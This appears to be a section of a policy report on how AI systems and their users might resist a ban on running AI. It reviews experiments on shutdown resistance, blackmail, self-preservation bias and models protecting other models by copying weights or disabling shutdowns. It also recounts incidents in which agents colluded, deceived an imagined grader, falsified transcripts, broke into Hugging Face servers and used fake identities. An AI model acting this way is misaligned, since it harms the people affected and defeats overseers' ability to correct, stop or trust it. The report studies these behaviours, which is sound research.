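The clarified instructions also produced full compliance from o3 and o4-mini, in 500 runs of each version. If a preference for staying on had mainly driven the models' behaviour, the threat of being wiped and a shutdown after the work was done should each have reduced compliance, but neither did. A weak preference is still possible, however. If a model resists with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no resistance in 1,000 runs is (1 − *p*)^1000, which is still 5 per cent when *p* is about 0.3 per cent. The test therefore can't rule out resistance in about three runs per thousand.

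Palisade's clarified instructions worked less well than the DeepMind team's when the team tried them, even though both seemed to ask for much the same thing. The team takes this as a sign that the test is too sensitive to wording to measure any wish to survive. It still sees a risk of accidents, because developers can't foresee every conflict between instructions that an agent will meet.

A commenter on the post objected that the explanation missed what was worrying about the original result. Staying on is useful for nearly any goal, the commenter argued, so a model that resists shutdown to finish its maths has followed the reasoning that safety researchers fear. An instruction can override that reasoning today, but it might not once training on long tasks has strengthened it. One of the investigators replied that a model can work out that a shutdown would disrupt its current task without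 having any general tendency to preserve itself. He argued that the experiment shows only this reasoning about the task, though it does not rule out the general tendency.

Researchers disagree more about what the experiments predict than about what happened in them. For a ban, this disagreement matters most with idle AI agents, which would resist shutdown only if they had a general tendency to do so.

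### Blackmail in a fictional company

In the best-known test from Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment*, Claude 4 read invented company emails implying that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 pm and was having an affair. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) reports that models in the study also leaked confidential defence plans and, in extreme versions, let people die to avoid deactivation. Some models did harmful things even when their only conflict with the company was over their replacement.

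Researchers have since repeated the blackmail test with a newer model. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports that Qwen3.6-27B blackmailed the supervisor in 121 of 240 runs, although its standing instructions gave it no goal. The much smaller Qwen3-8B did so once in 400 runs. Telling the larger model that the situation was real did not clearly change its rate. A goal of putting results before ethics raised the rate, but only when the goal was in the standing instructions.

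Small changes to a model's assigned role can also have large effects on its behaviour. In *Simple Role Assignment is Extraordinarily Effective for Safety Alignment* (2026), assigning GPT-4.1 the role of a principal cut its blackmail rate from 65 to 11 per cent in the affair scenario. In a similar scenario about bribery, assigning it the role of both principal and mother cut the rate from 36 to 8 per cent. If the blackmail came from a deep-seated determination to survive, a new role would presumably not reduce it so easily, but an operator could also undo the reduction by changing the role back.

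In March 2026, Google DeepMind researchers found that scheming for self-preservation almost vanished when they removed language stressing how important the goal was, according to Kahn's Fortune report *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026). The researchers said businesses almost never use such language. By contrast, Qwen3.6-27B blackmailed in half its runs without a stated goal. The results may not conflict, because the models and scenarios differed, but they show that it is risky to treat one model's rate as typical of AI.

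The scenario also gives the model unusual power over the one person who can prevent its shutdown. A legislature would impose a ban, and blackmailing a manager would not repeal it. At most, a model could delay its shutdown by frightening someone into hiding a copy or missing the deadline, and it would need private information about that person and a way to send messages.

### Models that judge their own replacement

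A model can also obstruct its removal by giving bad advice. Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 23 models to decide whether a company should replace one AI system with another that scored slightly better. Each model judged the same 1,000 cases twice, once as the system in use and once as its proposed successor. The researchers counted a case as self-preservation if the model recommended keeping the old system in the first role and installing the new one in the second.

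Thirteen of the 23 models did this in more than 40 per cent of cases. The rates ranged from 3.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7 per cent for a version of Grok 4. Newer models did not always do better. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored 20.3 per cent, while the later GPT-5.2 scored 61.3 per cent. When models played the old system, they often invented drawbacks of switching that they dismissed when they played the new one. The bias was greatest when the successor was less than two percentage points better, a gap at which a reasonable person might also hesitate to switch.

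A model that favours whichever side it is on may only be playing the part it was given. Migliarini and colleagues tested this by having models judge the cases as outsiders. In the most biased models, verdicts given as an outsider usually matched those given as the successor, so most of the bias appeared when the model was the system facing removal. This counts against the idea that the models simply promoted themselves in both roles, although a model might still treat defending its job as part of the incumbent's role.

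Telling models to accept replacement helped but was not always enough. It cut the rate from 76.6 to 32.1 per cent for one version of Qwen3-30B, and from 33.2 to 3.2 per cent for another version that reasons at length before answering. Describing the successor as an improved version of the old system also lowered both rates. When the researchers described the old system as a known security risk in a separate test, the rates for six models still ranged from 31 to 78 per cent. Three were lower than before and three were higher.

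Claude Sonnet 4.5's low score may not reflect good judgement. When the researchers used real product names and test results, it agreed to be replaced by nearly any rival, including some with worse test results. That might suit officials enforcing a ban, but it would make the model a poor adviser on which system to keep. A ban would also differ from these cases because no other system would replace the model. A model that accepts replacement because another system will serve the company better might object to a shutdown that leaves the company without one.

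### Models that protect other models

A ban on running AI would shut down many systems at once, and companies might use AI agents to help carry it out. Kahn describes an experiment led by Dawn Song, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. Her team asked seven models to assess another AI model or manage the files containing its weights at a fictional company. Doing the job properly would lead to the other model's shutdown. All seven sometimes tried to prevent the shutdown, although nobody had told them to.

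Some models raised the other model's marks to keep it above the cutoff, while others disabled its shutdown or copied its weights to another server. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown in 99.7 per cent of trials when the two had worked well together before. Gemini 3 Pro copied the weights in up to 97 per cent of trials. Claude Haiku 4.5 instead openly refused to take part, called the shutdown unethical and argued that the other model deserved an appeal. Models also protected those they had worked badly with, though less often.

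Information about another model made some systems more likely to protect themselves. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown in 31 per cent of trials with that information and 1 per cent without it. Song's team also tried the file-copying scenario in software that companies use to run agents, and Gemini 3.1 Pro frequently copied the weights there too.

Song says her instructions did not stress the importance of the task, so DeepMind's proposed explanation for earlier results does not fit well. But the models learned about the other system from documents that described their past relationship, and they may have been completing a story about friendship and betrayal that the documents outlined. Her team lists role-play, patterns in the training data, an overly broad idea of harm and a real inclination to preserve models as possible causes, and does not claim to know which is right. Kahn suggests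 that Claude might also have learned that deletion is something to prevent from its written principles, which mention Anthropic's promise to keep the weights of retired models.

Whatever the cause, a government would be unwise to rely on AI agents to confirm that other models had been deleted. It could instead have people delete the known copies and check the storage with ordinary software. A hidden copy would remain after the session that produced it ended, so even a brief lapse could do lasting damage to a ban, unlike a few extra minutes of coding.

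### Survival against the law

Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Survive at All Costs*, came closer to a legal test. They gave 20 models 1,000 invented dilemmas. In each, the model could follow ethics and the law but risk being shut down, or protect itself by doing something harmful. For instance, a system that allocated medical resources could secretly alter a competitor's test results. Unlike the laws in these dilemmas, which forbid harmful acts, a ban would forbid running the system at all.

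Each model had to give one line of thought for users to see and a hidden one that supposedly guided its real choice. Grok 4 chose the harmful option in 2.7 per cent of its visible answers and 68.2 per cent of its hidden ones. For GPT-5-Chat the figures were 0.9 and 92.7 per cent. Claude Opus 4.1 chose the harmful option in 2.9 per cent of its hidden answers, but declined to choose in about a third of cases.

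The hidden answers probably don't reveal what the models would do, because asking for a respectable public thought and a secret private one encourages a model to write a villain. When Lu and colleagues later asked three of the smaller models for a single choice, Llama-3.1-8B's harmful rate was 4.1 per cent, compared with 45.9 per cent in its hidden answers. One version of Qwen3-30B showed the reverse pattern, with 25.3 per cent of its visible answers harmful and 1.3 per cent of its hidden ones. Emphasising the mission still raised Qwen3-8B's harmful rate from 8.2 to 46.4 per cent in the single-choice version.

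The same researchers also had four models act as a company's financial manager, and warned each one in its instructions that it would lose the job if the company kept making losses. All four reported the accounts correctly in two profitable years. By the third year of losses, three models falsified the report in four of five runs, and the other did so in two of five. The rates are rough because each model had only five runs, but in this experiment the models broke an obvious rule without anyone offering them a list of choices.

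*The Law-Following AI Framework* uses Anthropic's earlier results to argue that a model could pretend to obey the law while people were watching and stop later, so the law would restrain AI no better than any other goal that developers try to instil. That is possible, but Anthropic did not design its experiment to test obedience to the law, so the results can't show that legal duties would fail as easily as business goals did.

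### What might explain the resistance

Early evidence for a learned drive to stay running came from questionnaires, with which Ethan Perez and colleagues found in 2023 that models expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown after more training on human ratings of their answers. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), which also has a model choose between staying on and stopping, warns that such a choice does not prove that the model has an aim or motive of self-preservation. The results from the blackmail runs without a stated goal, and the bias against replacement, are more consistent with a drive than the results from the maths problems. If models do have such a drive, the government would want to cut off agents' access to tools before announcing the date of a ban, which would be difficult if parliament debates the law in public.

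Eagerness to finish explains more of the behaviour in the coding and maths tests. It also fits the results of a simulation in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), in which agents had to cross a deadly poison zone to fetch treasure. GPT-4o and three smaller models completed the task only 33.3 per cent of the time, but GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro always carried on despite the danger. If eagerness to finish is the main cause, an order that cancelled the task might work better than a bare command to stop. A notice period before a ban would also reduce resistance, because operators could stop assigning new work and let agents finish what they had. The bargaining theory of war, however, suggests that notice would give a system with lasting goals more time to act.

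Unclear instructions would be the easiest cause of shutdown resistance to fix. A ban could require developers to give genuine shutdown orders a signature and rank them above every other instruction. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) cites a proof by Benavoli and colleagues that an ordinary scale of rewards cannot express the rule that a model must never disobey such an order, because the penalty would have to be infinite. The designer has to rank the order above all other goals instead, which is roughly what DeepMind's successful wording did in plain English. But the operator would have to install this fix, and someone running a forbidden copy at home would have no reason to do so.

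Role-play is harder to rule out. Models learn from many stories in which a machine fights to survive, and a test with a secret affair or a doomed colleague may prompt them to continue the plot. A real ban could do the same, since the news would be full of predictions that AI would fight back. A blackmail email would still reach its victim even if the model was playing a part, so changing the model's role or instructions might prevent more harm than trying to find out whether it meant the threat.

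Awareness of being tested could distort the results in either direction. A model might behave well because it suspects a safety test, or misbehave because it treats the shutdown as a puzzle to solve. In the DeepMind experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro considered whether the notice was part of the real challenge in 33 per cent of the runs in which it did not comply at once. Runs without immediate compliance were much rarer after the advance warning, but the model considered this possibility in 89 per cent of them. Migliarini and colleagues found that telling the reasoning version of Qwen3-30B "This is an evaluation" lowered its self-preservation rate from 33.2 to 19.7 per cent, although the model's results varied so much between runs that the drop could be due to chance.

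Biyani and colleagues tried to make their tests more realistic by using real developers' sessions. Two other AI models, acting as judges, gave these tests an average score of 0.79 for looking like an evaluation, about the same as the 0.81 they gave to transcripts from ordinary use. Tests built from standard tasks scored around 0.95 or higher. Rates of resistance in the realistic sessions were still low, which is mildly encouraging, but the judges' scores don't show what the tested models had noticed. A government could not safely assume that rates would be the same under a ban, and would need ways to stop AI systems that work without the systems' cooperation.

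Thorstad gives further reasons not to predict a catastrophe from Palisade's results. Palisade tested only one task, which involved no serious harm. Most of the resistance that remained under clearer instructions came from Grok 4, and DeepMind's wording removed the resistance in the models it tried. Later experiments weaken the points about the single task and Grok 4, because models from several companies have now resisted in several kinds of test. But these experiments do not show a model keeping itself running against people determined to turn it off.

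### An experiment on obedience to a ban

A direct test could reuse the recordings of agents at work and vary the reason given for the shutdown order. The operator would give no reason in one condition, and in another would explain that a new law forbids anyone to run the model. Both orders should carry a valid signature, or the test would again measure whether models reject orders from unverified senders. In a third condition, the operator would say that a law had cancelled the project but not banned AI, which would separate the effect of a ban from that of any legal interruption.

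The researchers could then change what the law would destroy. If a model stopped when the order covered only its present session but resisted when it covered every copy, eagerness to finish its task could not explain the difference. The researchers could also include other companies' models, to see whether the protective behaviour in Song's experiment extends to a general ban. Some models should be idle when the order arrives. Others should learn of the law several simulated weeks in advance and have ordinary tools in the meantime, so the researchers could see whether they prepared for it.

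To show with 95 per cent confidence that a model resists less than once in 1,000 trials, the researchers would need about 3,000 trials in each condition, with no resistance in any of them. They would also have to make the law believable without training models on the test, perhaps by writing new statutes and news reports for each round.

The most useful experimental condition would give a model conflicting instructions from the government and its operator. Perez recounts that when the US government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to bar foreigners from two of its models, the company withdrew them for everyone, so neither model had to choose whom to obey. Under a ban, an operator in hiding might tell a model to ignore a genuine government order and keep working. Developers train models to follow their operators, and the more reliably a model does so, the more useful it would be to someone breaking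 the law. If the model kept working as instructed, the operator would be the one resisting the ban.

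## Incidents: AI agents acting outside their limits

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing disregarded their instructions, found a way to message one another and broke into another company's servers. The episode shows what a large group of agents can do outside its limits. This is relevant to steps 3 to 5 of the imagined conflict, in which running copies get network access, act against people's wishes and have to be removed. The episode can't show how agents would react to a ban, because no law prohibited running them.

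### The attack on Hugging Face

The victim was Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, 898 tasks that measure how well a model can exploit software flaws. An agent proves success by retrieving a piece of data called a flag, and the instructions allow it to use only one specified flaw. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks cannot be solved with the specified flaw. In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI counts 198 tasks that no model has solved in the company's tests. These made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another.

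About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, with its cybersecurity safeguards switched off. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no open connection to the internet. But the agents all fetched software from the same internal store, and some found they could leave messages there.

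Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what happened next in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, using more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' private reasoning. Two of them work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted a request for ideas. Within a few hours more than 50 agents were using the message board, and about 1,200 eventually used it. The next morning an agent with the same task and a much larger computing budget took over the first agent's notes and began assigning work to the others.

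The agents soon worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it. But the ExploitGym paper had led them to believe that a grader would inspect their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained the flag improperly. Hundreds of them tried to deceive this grader, which did not exist. OpenAI was not checking transcripts, so an agent could have scored full marks by handing in the flag.

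Some agents thought Hugging Face might hold records that would reveal how the grader worked. On 10 July one of them found Hugging Face passwords that people had left exposed on the internet. Early the next day it found a way to extract data from the company's servers, and hundreds of agents dropped their other projects to join in. About 700 eventually took part, including more than 90 per cent of the 533 that had already been using the board for at least four hours. According to OpenAI, they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence that they had tampered with its public models and datasets.

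### What the agents wanted

Wijk and colleagues used AI tools to classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several reasons per agent.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| Seeing what they could find | 44 |
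| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The main motive was learning about the grader in around 60 per cent of cases and finding solutions or records in roughly 30 per cent. OpenAI gives more weight to the search for solutions, but on either account the agents were trying to pass a test. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

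The list does not include self-preservation. The AI tools chose the categories themselves, so they would probably have found a widespread wish to avoid shutdown, but they could have missed a rare one. The investigators did not have time to check the results carefully.

The agents' actions are better evidence than these labels. Some agents ended or endangered their own runs to get information for the others. In one type of experiment, an agent had to disable the software it was supposed to attack, in the hope that an easier version would replace it. If that failed, the agent would almost certainly fail its task. A coordinator told one volunteer to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath". Other agents crashed while testing ways to falsify their transcripts.

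Sanders' office quoted the line "We should obey collective", which comes from the private reasoning of an agent that had agreed to one of these experiments. The agent then tried to put the experiment off for two hours, and another agent pressed it to keep its word. The first agent was reluctant because it would be giving up its remaining computing budget, and with it any chance of passing.

Agents that thought they had already failed were the easiest to recruit. Many had seen the flag too early and assumed that the grader would reject them whatever they did. But an agent that still expected to pass removed its own experiment minutes before submitting its answer, because the risk of spoiling its result was too high. This resembles the game theorists' point that a penalty cannot deter a system with nothing left to lose. An order to shut down every running model would leave at least the agents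 that cared about finishing their work with nothing left to lose.

Most agents could tell they were doing something wrong. One dismissed its doubts with the words "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back. One refused to join the attack, and another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it considered this social engineering (manipulating people to gain access). But Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did. So a government could not count on AI agents to report others that broke a ban.

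### Work that outlasts an agent

The agents showed little concern for their own survival but tried to preserve their work. The agent that started the board packed its findings into a file for its better-funded successor. When unexplained resets began to wipe agents' recent memory, some backed up their notes on the board, and one built a system to log the resets automatically. For a group that works like this, losing a member matters much less than losing the shared notes.

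OpenAI had already tried removing the messages that agents had been leaving one another since May. On 26 June, some of the agents gained administrator access to the software store. After the store crashed on 4 July, OpenAI took it offline, revoked the agents' passwords and moved to a fresh copy with no messages on it. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and by the evening of 8 July the new agents had built another message board. They ran on a model that had trained while the earlier boards existed, and OpenAI thinks the training had rewarded this kind of communication.

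On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found keys and code that the earlier agents had left in the store, and used them to regain administrator access. Officials enforcing a ban would face the same problem if they stopped every agent but left its files in place, because a new agent that someone started later might use those files.

These events make it more plausible that AI systems could act together, as Salib and Goldstein assume when they treat all AI as one player. The agents divided up work, set up mailboxes and, after a case of mistaken identity, signed important messages cryptographically. They also got in one another's way. One announced a risky step and allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and another found that someone had overwritten its work despite its request to wait. Nearly all of them ran on one model and had the same goal. The systems covered by a national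 ban would not all have that in common.

### The British runs on the open internet

Later that month the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar problem on a smaller scale. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which agents built on seven models tried to solve a cybersecurity challenge. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards. In 10 runs the agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs.

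In the most serious case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, then created several fake identities to persuade one of them to approve the code. Another agent left public messages offering to work with any agent on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents followed the instructions.

Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone, but Pinsent Masons, a law firm, notes that AISI had not explicitly said what they were prohibited from doing online. Some of the prompts also led agents to believe that they could not solve the challenge within its rules, although other agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed. AISI can't yet say how far the agents understood that the people were real, and a similar doubt applies to the laboratory experiments on shutdown.

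The fake identities matter most for a ban, because step 4 of the scenario includes an AI system recruiting people to help it avoid removal. This agent attempted something close to that for the sake of a test. The attempt failed because the maintainer was careful. Anthropic had also disclosed breakouts during its own tests, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*.

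### When people stepped in

People intervened at least five times in the two incidents.

| What people did | How agents reacted | How long it took |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI took the software store offline, 5 July | New agents built another message board three days later | 8 days after an alert linked agents to the store |
| Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents, 13 July | Some noticed that their passwords had failed, and waited or told the others | About 2 days after the first break-in |
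| OpenAI stopped the tests, 20 July | No resistance reported | 1 day after the alert; 10 days to shut down the last version found of that family of models |
| A maintainer challenged an agent's code, late July | The agent made its earlier posts look harmless and considered a new identity | The code never went in |
| AISI ended all its runs, 28 July | No resistance reported | Within 1 hour of the alert |

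Only the agent in the dispute with the maintainer pushed back against a person, and it was defending its code, not its own existence. The agents that Hugging Face shut out may not have known that anyone had acted against them. One thought the server was overloaded and decided to wait for it to recover. Many of the others, including all the main coordinators of the attack, had already stopped at the same time early on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process killed them but don't know what it was.

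The agents worked hard to get round automatic security checks. They also found ways to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran, and at least 96 transcripts contain such falsified entries. All the falsified entries that the investigators found were small trials, aimed at the imaginary grader and not at human readers. The technique would still prevent inspectors from relying on an agent's own records to establish what it had done or whether it had stopped.

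Human decisions caused much of the delay at OpenAI. On 27 June, after a monitoring tool raised an alert, staff traced the activity to ExploitGym agents that were using the software store as a message board. The on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the run. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists this kind of failure among the report's main revelations. OpenAI paused some tests in early July, after the store crashed, but did not shut ExploitGym down until 20 July, a week after the attack on Hugging Face had ended.

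AISI was quicker once it noticed, but its agents had already been misbehaving for about three days. Both organisations could end the runs because they controlled the machines. The OpenAI agents had got into other companies' computers, but neither report describes an agent copying its own model weights there. An agent running on a hidden copy of a banned model would be much harder to stop.

Like Hugging Face, a government would often start with damage on its own servers and no certainty about who caused it. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI system had attacked it. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. The two companies did not realise that they were probably investigating the same incident until 20 July, when they compared stolen passwords. Two hostile governments would share such evidence less readily, which would make the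 mistaken retaliation in step 6 more likely.

OpenAI found that models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it gave them the instructions and software that its customers get. Commercial agents would therefore probably behave much better than the ones in these tests. But someone running a forbidden copy at home could leave out those protections, so the July incidents may be a better guide to the agents that survived a ban than to those people use now.

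### What the investigators could examine

OpenAI supplied nearly all the evidence about its agents and set the terms of the outside inquiry. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at the company, and OpenAI could remove anything confidential from their report, though they say it removed nothing important without explanation. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that they could examine events only up to 13 July. OpenAI began shutting the agents down a week later, so no outsider has published an account of the period when resistance to shutdown was most likely to appear.

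The inquiry also did not examine whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. METR thinks a full investigation should, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* wanted investigators to have the kind of access that American crash investigators have, required by law if companies would not grant it. The most useful question for assessing a ban would be what the agents did when their operators tried to stop them.

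Even with better access, investigators would still need AI to read the evidence. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, reports that Hugging Face traced about 17,600 of the attackers' actions and used a model with published weights to decipher most of the agents' disguised instructions. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits from OpenAI for analysis by GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was studying, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. Even so, they considered the job completely infeasible in the time available without AI. A government that banned such models would have to exempt its investigators or accept much slower investigations.

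## Surveys and user studies: how people respond when an AI is taken away

In August 2025, OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, a popular ChatGPT model, but users protested so fiercely that the company restored it within days. OpenAI withdrew it again in February 2026 and did not bring it back, even though users protested more than before. The removal of GPT-4o is the closest thing so far to a trial of a ban on running existing models. It was milder than a ban, because a company made the decision and users could switch to another chatbot the same afternoon.

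### The two withdrawals of GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o without notice when it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, restored it for paying subscribers within five days, according to Clubic's *Pourquoi l'abandon de ChatGPT-4o par OpenAI crée un tollé* (2026). Free users did not get it back.

The subscribers' victory was incomplete. In late September the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system could switch models during a conversation about sensitive or emotional topics, whichever model the user had picked. People who confided in GPT-4o could therefore lose it in the conversations that mattered most to them.

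On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said it had brought the model back earlier because some subscribers needed time to move their work and liked the model's warmth. It said newer models now offered similar qualities, and only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. The announcement did not mention the several lawsuits the company faced by then over deaths, some involving people who had discussed suicide with GPT-4o at length.

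Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many people make up the 0.1 per cent of users who chose GPT-4o. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) estimates about 100,000, assuming 100 million daily users, while Clubic estimates 800,000, assuming 800 million users. The percentage also understates the model's appeal if OpenAI counted free users, who couldn't choose it.

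OpenAI kept GPT-4o available through its API, which lets other companies' software send requests to a model. It removed the version closest to the one in ChatGPT four days after the retirement, and Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) reports that OpenAI will remove GPT-4o from the API altogether on 14 January 2027. The whole withdrawal will then have taken 17 months, making it far more gradual than a ban with a single deadline would be.

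### What the protesters objected to

Users organised under the hashtag #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts that 381 accounts made on X between 6 and 14 August 2025. Two researchers read every post. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13 per cent described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. Some users had given it a name and thought its personality would not survive on another model. Others had spent months learning how to get good work out of it.

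Losing the choice seems to have made the protest more political. Of the posts that mentioned it, 27.7 per cent used the language of rights, compared with 14.9 per cent of the rest. Among posts with the strongest language, such as "forced" or "imposed", the share was 51.6 per cent, but that figure is uncertain because there were only 31 such posts. Expressions of grief did not increase in the same way. People who already think in terms of rights may also be quicker to say that somebody has forced them. But every ban is compulsory, so a government should expect opponents to argue about their rights as well as the product they have lost.

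*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) covers a much longer period of the protest, using 61,846 original posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026. About 27,560 of them contained a specific demand, and some contained several.

| Demand | Share of posts with a demand |
|---|---|
| OpenAI should explain itself and take responsibility | 46.3% |
| Restore or keep GPT-4o | 42.1% |
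| Stop altering how the model behaves | 20.9% |
| Let users control which model they use | 19.8% |
| Stop portraying users as addicted or deluded | 12.9% |
| Respect the rights or welfare of people or AI | 12.2% |
| Give fair notice and adequate replacements | 11.6% |
| Preserve the model or let users run it themselves | 3.5% |
| Compensate users | 1.1% |

OpenAI's conduct explains some of the anger. During the launch of GPT-5, staff asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy. In November 2025 a member of its technical staff posted that the model was insufficiently aligned and wrote, "I hope it dies soon". Officials who mocked the users of a banned system would presumably provoke a similar reaction.

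The percentages in the table are provisional. GPT-4o mini sorted the posts into categories, and Wu has so far checked only how it sorted the reasons people gave, using 200 posts, five AI models and one human reader. Wu has not yet run the same checks on the demands.

The posts also came from a small and very active group. Wu counted 6,270 accounts, which posted almost ten times each on average. The #Keep4o Community (2026) claims more than a million posts in total in its May 2026 dossier. That figure and Wu's lower total could both be right, because Wu left out replies and reposts. The dossier also cites 61,846 analysed posts, the same number as in Wu's study, which appeared three months later. The campaign may have had Wu's data before publication, and the two sources should count as one piece of evidence.

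### From petitions to home-made copies

Most of the resistance was lawful and familiar. More than 20,000 people signed a petition, and many threatened to cancel their subscriptions. Users in China, who were already getting round their government's block on ChatGPT, wrote to OpenAI's investors, according to The Hans India's *Users mourn the loss of their ‘romantic’ companion as OpenAI retires GPT-4o*. Supporters later paid for a Times Square billboard to mark the model's birthday, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI replaced GPT-4o but some users still refuse to let it die* (2026). The vendor AI CERTs mentions small gatherings outside OpenAI's San Francisco office, though nobody else appears to have confirmed them.

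In the two weeks between the announcement and the shutdown, some users tried to keep GPT-4o going themselves. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that they set up their own versions through the API and used the original GPT-4o to train them. A version that only sends requests through the API runs on OpenAI's servers, so it stops working when the company ends access. A user who trains a separate model to imitate GPT-4o can keep it after the shutdown, though the imitation may be poor. A ban with a year's notice would give people much longer to make copies, at least of models whose weights they could obtain.

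The campaign also wants the original model. A Chinese translation of its February press release, the #keep4o movement's *#keep4o 社群新聞稿 敬請轉發* (2026), lists demands for restored access, publication of the weights and a signed apology. 凤凰网's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) describes a newer proposal from 7 October, in which a supporter asked OpenAI to release the finished weights as an archive while keeping its training data and methods secret. If OpenAI agreed, a future ban on running GPT-4o would have to be enforced against thousands of devoted users who already had copies. In Wu's study, only 3.5 per cent of the posts that made a demand asked for anything of this kind, but the study ended six weeks after the retirement, when many people still hoped to get the model back.

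The evidence of anything worse is weak. TBPN Digest's *OpenAI's GPT-4o deprecation triggers user revolt* (2025) reports, based on one person's account, that OpenAI employees received threatening messages that November, many apparently written by AI. *The alignment problem is upstream of the model*, an essay written with AI assistance, describes death threats in which users passed on GPT-4o's own words. If that happened, it would resemble the step in the imagined conflict where an AI system recruits people to prevent its removal. But a chatbot will usually draft an angry letter for anyone who asks, so AI-written threats would not show that the model had started the campaign. Nobody appears to have tried to steal the weights or damage a data center.

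### Replika and the companion that changed

Users can feel they have lost an AI companion even when it stays online. In 2023 the companion app Replika removed the erotic role-play that subscribers had been paying for. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024) examines whether users felt they were dealing with a different companion afterwards. It reports that a chatbot that had flirted back the day before now answered "let's change the subject". The company may have adjusted its filters several more times, but the results suggest that the first change affected users most. Another study, which Lai summarises, found that users experienced the change as the death of their companion and accused the company of betrayal.

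New York is about to impose a partial ban of this kind. In October 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul signed a law that prohibits a dozen features of companion chatbots when they talk to children, including any suggestion that the chatbot has emotions or a real relationship with the child. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and a company that breaks it could have to shut down its chatbot and destroy data, as the Associated Press reports in Boston 25 News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*. Children who lose a companion will have little political power, so they may react by evading the restrictions, for instance by lying about their age.

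Lai also describes Jaime Banks's research on Soulmate, a companion app that shut down completely. Some users thought their companion's personality could exist outside the app, and tried to recreate it on another service. Those who thought it belonged to the app mourned it as dead. If the same difference appeared under a national ban, the first group would be more likely to look for a foreign service or an illegal model at home, and the second would have more reason to protest. The GPT-4o users mostly resembled the second group, and only 2.3 per cent of the posts Wu classified were mainly about alternatives.

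Attachment also takes time. Wu cites a 12-week study of 25 Replika users in which relationships generally formed gradually, although users varied widely. A government that banned a new kind of AI companion soon after its launch would probably meet less resistance than one that waited several years.

### People who speak for an AI

Some users believe they are defending the AI's interests as well as their own. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), Adele Lopez describes chatbot personas that persuade their users to do things for them, including "awakening" more such personas. Users post on Reddit on a persona's behalf and share text that other people can paste into a chatbot to produce a similar character. Lopez calls these characters spiral personas because they keep returning to spirals as a quasi-religious theme. She thinks most of the relationships between users and personas are parasitic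 but few involve psychosis.

A persona that consists of written instructions would be hard to ban, because deleting one company's model would not delete the instructions, and a user could try them on any other model that still worked. If people want to help it, such a persona can outlast a model without anyone copying weights or breaking into a system.

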